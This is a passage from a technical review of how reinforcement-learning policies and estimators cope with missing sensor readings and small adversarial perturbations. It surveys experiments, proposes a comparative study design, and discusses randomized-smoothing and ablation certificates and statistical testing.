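*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) addresses both problems by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each bit of information the policy takes from an observation beyond what it could have predicted. The policy therefore learns to predict what comes next and tends toward situations where its predictions are accurate. In a driving simulation, it overtook less and kept a larger distance from the car in front.

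To test the policy on missing data, the researchers dropped whole observations at random, and the policy used its own predictions in their place. It had not been trained with missing observations. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, it did about as well as the alternatives when no observations were missing and better when many were missing.

The paper also reports two attacks on Ant. In the first, the adversary moves the robot itself into a slightly different state. Only the second fits the SA-MDP, because there the adversary changes just the observation, which it does at every step. Policies that used fewer bits received higher reward under the second attack. However, the adversary made only three small search steps each time, and the paper doesn't name the norm that limits the changes, so these results cannot be compared directly with ℓ∞ results.

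Using less information therefore seems to help with both missing data and attacks, but no single policy was tested on both. The missing-data tests used HalfCheetah and Walker2D, while the attack tests used Ant. The missing-data tests also removed all sensor readings for short random periods, rather than those from a few chosen sensors for the whole episode.

Raffin and colleagues went further and used no sensor readings in the policy. Each joint follows a repeating wave, and an optimiser tunes its height, timing and speed. This open-loop policy has about a dozen tunable parameters. On five simulated robots, it performed about as well as PPO, though not as well as Soft Actor-Critic.

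The researchers then disturbed the first reading in each robot's observation by adding random noise, fixing it at zero, or fixing it at 5. Soft Actor-Critic's performance fell quickly, while the open-loop policy was unaffected. Nothing in the observation marked the fixed values as replacements, so the zero is an unmarked deletion and the 5 is sparse arbitrary corruption. Training with noise on that reading made Soft Actor-Critic much less sensitive to it. The researchers conclude that the standard policy had come to depend on a reading that was never essential.

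An open-loop policy, which uses no sensors, is a useful baseline in any test. If a trained policy with one dead sensor gets less reward than the open-loop policy, its remaining readings are doing more harm than good.

### When a missing observation matters

Short outages add a question of timing. Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025), in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, measured how much return a robot loses if it receives no observation for the next h steps:

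value of sensing = expected return with normal sensing − expected return after h steps without it

The experiments used seven simulated tasks and policies that plan several actions ahead, so a robot could continue its plan during a gap. For each state examined, the experiments included gaps of 1 to 100 steps, with five runs at each length.

Most policies did just as well when they received an observation only once every five steps. In three tabletop tasks, such as placing a pod in a coffee machine, a single observation at the start was almost enough. But at some moments, missing observations hurt performance badly. In one task, a robot throws a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. If it stops tracking the ball at the wrong time, the ball hits the rim.

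A test with random outages can miss a critical step. If one step in a 1,000-step episode is critical, a 20-step outage that starts at a random time covers it in about 2% of episodes. The tester should start outages at many different points and examine the most harmful outages separately.

These results don't show that robots can usually do without their sensors. The seven simulators were deterministic, so a perfect planner could calculate every later state from the first complete observation. When Krishna and colleagues added random movements to a small grid world, gaps in observation did more harm. Their robots also had accurate information about the world before each gap, which a robot with a permanently dead sensor does not have.

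### Does protection carry over?

Neither these experiments nor the training studies in the previous section train a policy against one threat model and then measure its worst-case performance under the other. Robustness may carry over in some cases, but nobody has shown that it does reliably.

The clearest evidence against it comes from *From Faults to Features* (2025), in which Brandt, Puetz and colleagues trained a network to restore damaged recordings and then to estimate a racing car's sideways speed from 11 other signals. In one version, the damage only replaced readings with their average, which deletes them without marking them as missing. In another, it also included constant offsets and random noise.

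The first version performed best when the researchers replaced a reading with its average. But when they shifted one signal by a standard deviation on a track that was not in the training data, it did worse than a network trained without damaged signals, so training for missing values had made it more vulnerable to wrong ones. The version trained with all three kinds of damage performed best with offsets. It also did well when a signal was doubled, an error absent from its training.

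The researchers then used a similar network in a real Lexus, where it estimated the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. A conventional controller used this estimate to steer while the researchers corrupted one wheel-speed signal at a time. With an unprepared network, the safety driver had to take over on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual edge of the track on the second. Adding an offset to the signal caused large errors, but replacing the signal with its average had little effect. With the prepared network, the car stayed on course, though it became unstable when the forward-speed signal failed.

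This study concerns an estimator, not a reinforcement learning policy, and a constant offset in one signal is not an ℓ∞ attack. Still, its result is a reason not to assume that training with deletions prepares a system for small errors. The reverse assumption is also doubtful, since the classifiers mentioned earlier were trained against small ℓ∞ changes and then failed when an attacker changed 20 pixels.

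Some evidence also suggests that training for one threat can help with the other to a limited extent. Yang and Xu trained their diffusion model only to remove noise, yet the same kind of model could fill in missing readings once those readings were identified. Training with deletions can likewise help against corrupted sensors if the corrupted ones can be identified. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated car a model that predicts its sensor readings. When the readings differed greatly from the predictions, the car switched off the sensors responsible. It could drive with the rest because it had trained with randomly missing sensors.

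This worked with up to five corrupted sensors and no fault signal, but at least one sensor always stayed clean. Small errors in every sensor at once would leave no clean sensor to rely on, and might be too small to detect.

### The missing experiment

Results from separate papers cannot answer the question. Stahlhofen and colleagues trained with Soft Actor-Critic, while most of the ℓ∞ results come from PPO, and even the number of inputs for Ant differs. A proper comparison would train four groups of policies with the same algorithm, network and number of steps:

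| Group | Readings go missing in training | Penalty for sensitivity to small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Deletion only | Yes | No |
| Small errors only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Every policy would then go through the full test described above. If the policies trained only against deletions have a higher worst-case return under ℓ∞ attacks than the standard policies, protection against deletions carries over to small errors. Comparing the policies trained only against small errors with the standard policies under the worst deletion tests whether protection against small errors carries over to deletions.

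A policy trained without missing readings has never received a mask indicator of 1, so its weights for the indicators are still at their random starting values. Setting an indicator to 1 would give the policy a meaningless signal, so in the second comparison both groups should receive the fill value with the indicator left at 0.

The experiment also needs enough training runs. Suppose the worst-case return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 600. With ten runs per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 268, so a real difference of 500 could easily be mistaken for chance. Twenty runs per group reduce the standard error to 190. The researchers should also report the undisturbed return, since a policy with a higher undisturbed return may also have a higher return under attack without being more robust.

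### Guarantees for a whole episode

A test can miss the strongest attack, whereas a certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can do more than a certain amount of damage.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtain one by adding random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. If the noise is much larger than the attack, the policy's input looks almost the same with and without the attack. The adversary has a total budget B for the episode, measured in the ℓ2 norm:

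√(sum of all squared changes to all readings at all steps) ≤ B

The adversary may see everything that has happened so far and can save its budget for critical moments. In the video game Pong, for example, it could wait until the ball is near the paddle. Earlier certificates guaranteed that the attack would not change the policy's action at each step, but if that guarantee fails at even one step, it gives no useful limit on the total loss. Kumar and colleagues instead directly guarantee a minimum total reward.

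They prove that no such adversary can do better than the worst case in which it spends the whole budget on one reading at the first step. The problem then reduces to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are B apart. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the policy reaches a target return with probability p without an attack, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

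Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the guaranteed probability is 91% for a budget of 0.2 and 50% for a budget of 0.465. In Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average score was higher than the score undefended policies achieved under attack.

An ℓ2 budget of 0.465 is small for a long episode. If an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.05 changes all 17 of the walker's readings by the full 0.05 for 1,000 steps, the total perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5. The budget would cover such an attack only up to ε = 0.0036.

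The paper doesn't discuss deletions, but its definition implies when the guarantee covers them. Replacing a reading with zero uses an amount of the perturbation budget equal to the square root of the sum of the deleted values squared. A normalised reading is typically about 1 away from zero, so deleting it for 1,000 steps uses about 32. The guarantee therefore covers only very short deletions, or readings that stay extremely close to the fill value. A mask indicator makes this worse if it is part of the protected input, because changing a flag from 0 to 1 for the whole 1,000-step episode uses about 32 on its own.

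### Random masks as a defence

Random deletion can also provide a certificate against sparse corruption. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed the method for image classifiers in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. It keeps k of an image's d pixels, chosen at random, and classifies the image from those pixels. It repeats this many times and returns the most common class.

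If an attacker changes ρ pixels, most of the random samples may contain none of them, and the answers for those samples cannot change. The share of votes for any answer can therefore change by at most the probability that a sample contains a changed pixel:

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k)

C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, of which the method keeps 45, changing eight pixels gives Δ = 0.38. If one answer has more than 88% of the votes, it keeps its majority after any such attack. With these settings, the classifier was right on about 97% of the images, and half of all images had a guarantee against at least eight changed pixels.

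Levine and Feizi also had to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. They encode a pixel of brightness s as (s, 1 − s), so a black pixel is (0, 1), and they encode a missing pixel as (0, 0). This serves the same purpose as a mask indicator.

The guarantee holds whatever values the attacker gives the affected pixels. It also covers deletions, because a sample that doesn't contain the deleted pixel stays the same. But it applies to classifiers and would be difficult to use for a robot. With 17 readings, one of them false, Δ is k/17. Even if every vote agreed, the method could keep no more than eight readings, so the walker would have to choose good actions with more than half of its sensors missing. Its torques are also continuous, so there is no simple majority vote. Any resulting guarantee would be per step, with the weakness that Kumar and colleagues point out.

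For a few fixed and flagged deletions, ordinary testing can give a similar, but statistical, assurance. If the walker completes 580 independent episodes without a fall under each of its 17 single-sensor masks, the tester can be 95% confident that its chance of falling is below 1% under all 17. That takes 9,860 episodes in total. The same assurance for all 136 pairs of missing sensors takes 787 episodes per pair, or about 107,000 in total. The assurance applies only to the conditions tested, so testing on a flat simulated floor provides none about a wet floor.
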